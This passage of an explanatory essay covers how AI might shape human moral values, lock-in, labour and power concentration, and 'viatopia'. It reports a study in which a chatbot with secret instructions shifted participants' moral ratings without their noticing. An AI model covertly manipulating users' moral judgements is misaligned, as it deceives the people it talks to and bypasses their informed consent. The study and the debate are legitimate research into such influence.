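Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt as their users change. But in their model, the best values are those that benefit people most in their circumstances, and these may not be morally better. If keeping slaves became profitable, an assistant that adapted quickly would do less to hold its user back from doing so.

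Finally, AI could remove the economy's need for human labour, one of the conditions that may have favoured liberal values. A government that no longer relied on its people's work might stop listening to them, as in some oil states. Goldstein and Salib think the comparison is misleading because those states own the oil and need few citizens to extract it. If many citizens owned AI systems and paid tax on the profits, the government would still need their cooperation. Even if one private company owned all the AI, they argue, voters could elect a government to tax it, though this assumes that elections would still decide who holds power.

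### Five minutes with a chatbot

Some evidence already suggests that AI can change people's moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of fairly mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts a third time.

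In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's mind. It argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for either one if it was exactly 5. In the other four conversations, a second chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

| Conversation | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
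|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless subjects (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved ratings about half a point towards leniency and more than a point towards strictness. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small, and on the overall measure that effect had disappeared two weeks later.

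The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings often become less extreme when people repeat them, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Teng and colleagues checked this by looking at the acts that people had rated high or low before a harmless conversation. Those ratings didn't change significantly during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But two weeks later, the high ratings in this comparison group had also fallen, so the size of the lasting effect is less certain than it appears in the table.

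The sample was small and young, and people may hold firmer views on slavery than on a manager's favouritism. The experiment also used a chatbot instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show how ordinary chatbots affect their users. But the same system could make people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could use this method to spread good or bad values.

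AI persuasion can also correct mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. For moral views, as for factual ones, it matters whether the system gives people accurate information and whether they can check it.

### Alternatives to the default

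Someone who expects little from unguided history may want to put a wiser group in charge. Goldstein and Salib imagine a group with good morals that seizes power and has a 20 per cent chance of eventually achieving half of the best possible value. On average, the takeover would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value, so liberal institutions would be a much better choice if they were certain to achieve 45 per cent.

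If liberal institutions would achieve only 5 per cent, the low end of MacAskill's range, the takeover instead looks twice as good as keeping them. But the calculation assumes that the group's values are good, and its members got those values from the same history they distrust. If the chance that they have the right values and succeed is only 1 in 100, the takeover is worth half a per cent, and its value could be negative if failure led to a lasting tyranny. Moorhouse and MacAskill also oppose concentrating power, because that makes it less likely that anyone with the right moral view will have a say.

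MacAskill's own aim is "viatopia", a state of society from which people could guide themselves towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. It would probably have little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. One version is a "long reflection", in which people might spend centuries considering what is good before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib object that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would become about 360 times larger in 200 years. To finish reflecting before such a large change, people would have to stop the growth, which might take a very illiberal government. If they reflected while the economy grew, it isn't clear how the long reflection would differ from what liberal societies already do.

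An AI system might do centuries of reflection in an hour. If it concluded that nearly everyone was badly wrong about something, a government could impose that conclusion or let the system argue for it in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib prefer public argument, but suspect the system might struggle to convince people. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. A conclusion about hens would be easier to explain, but most people would still have to give up something they enjoy for animals that can do nothing for them in return.
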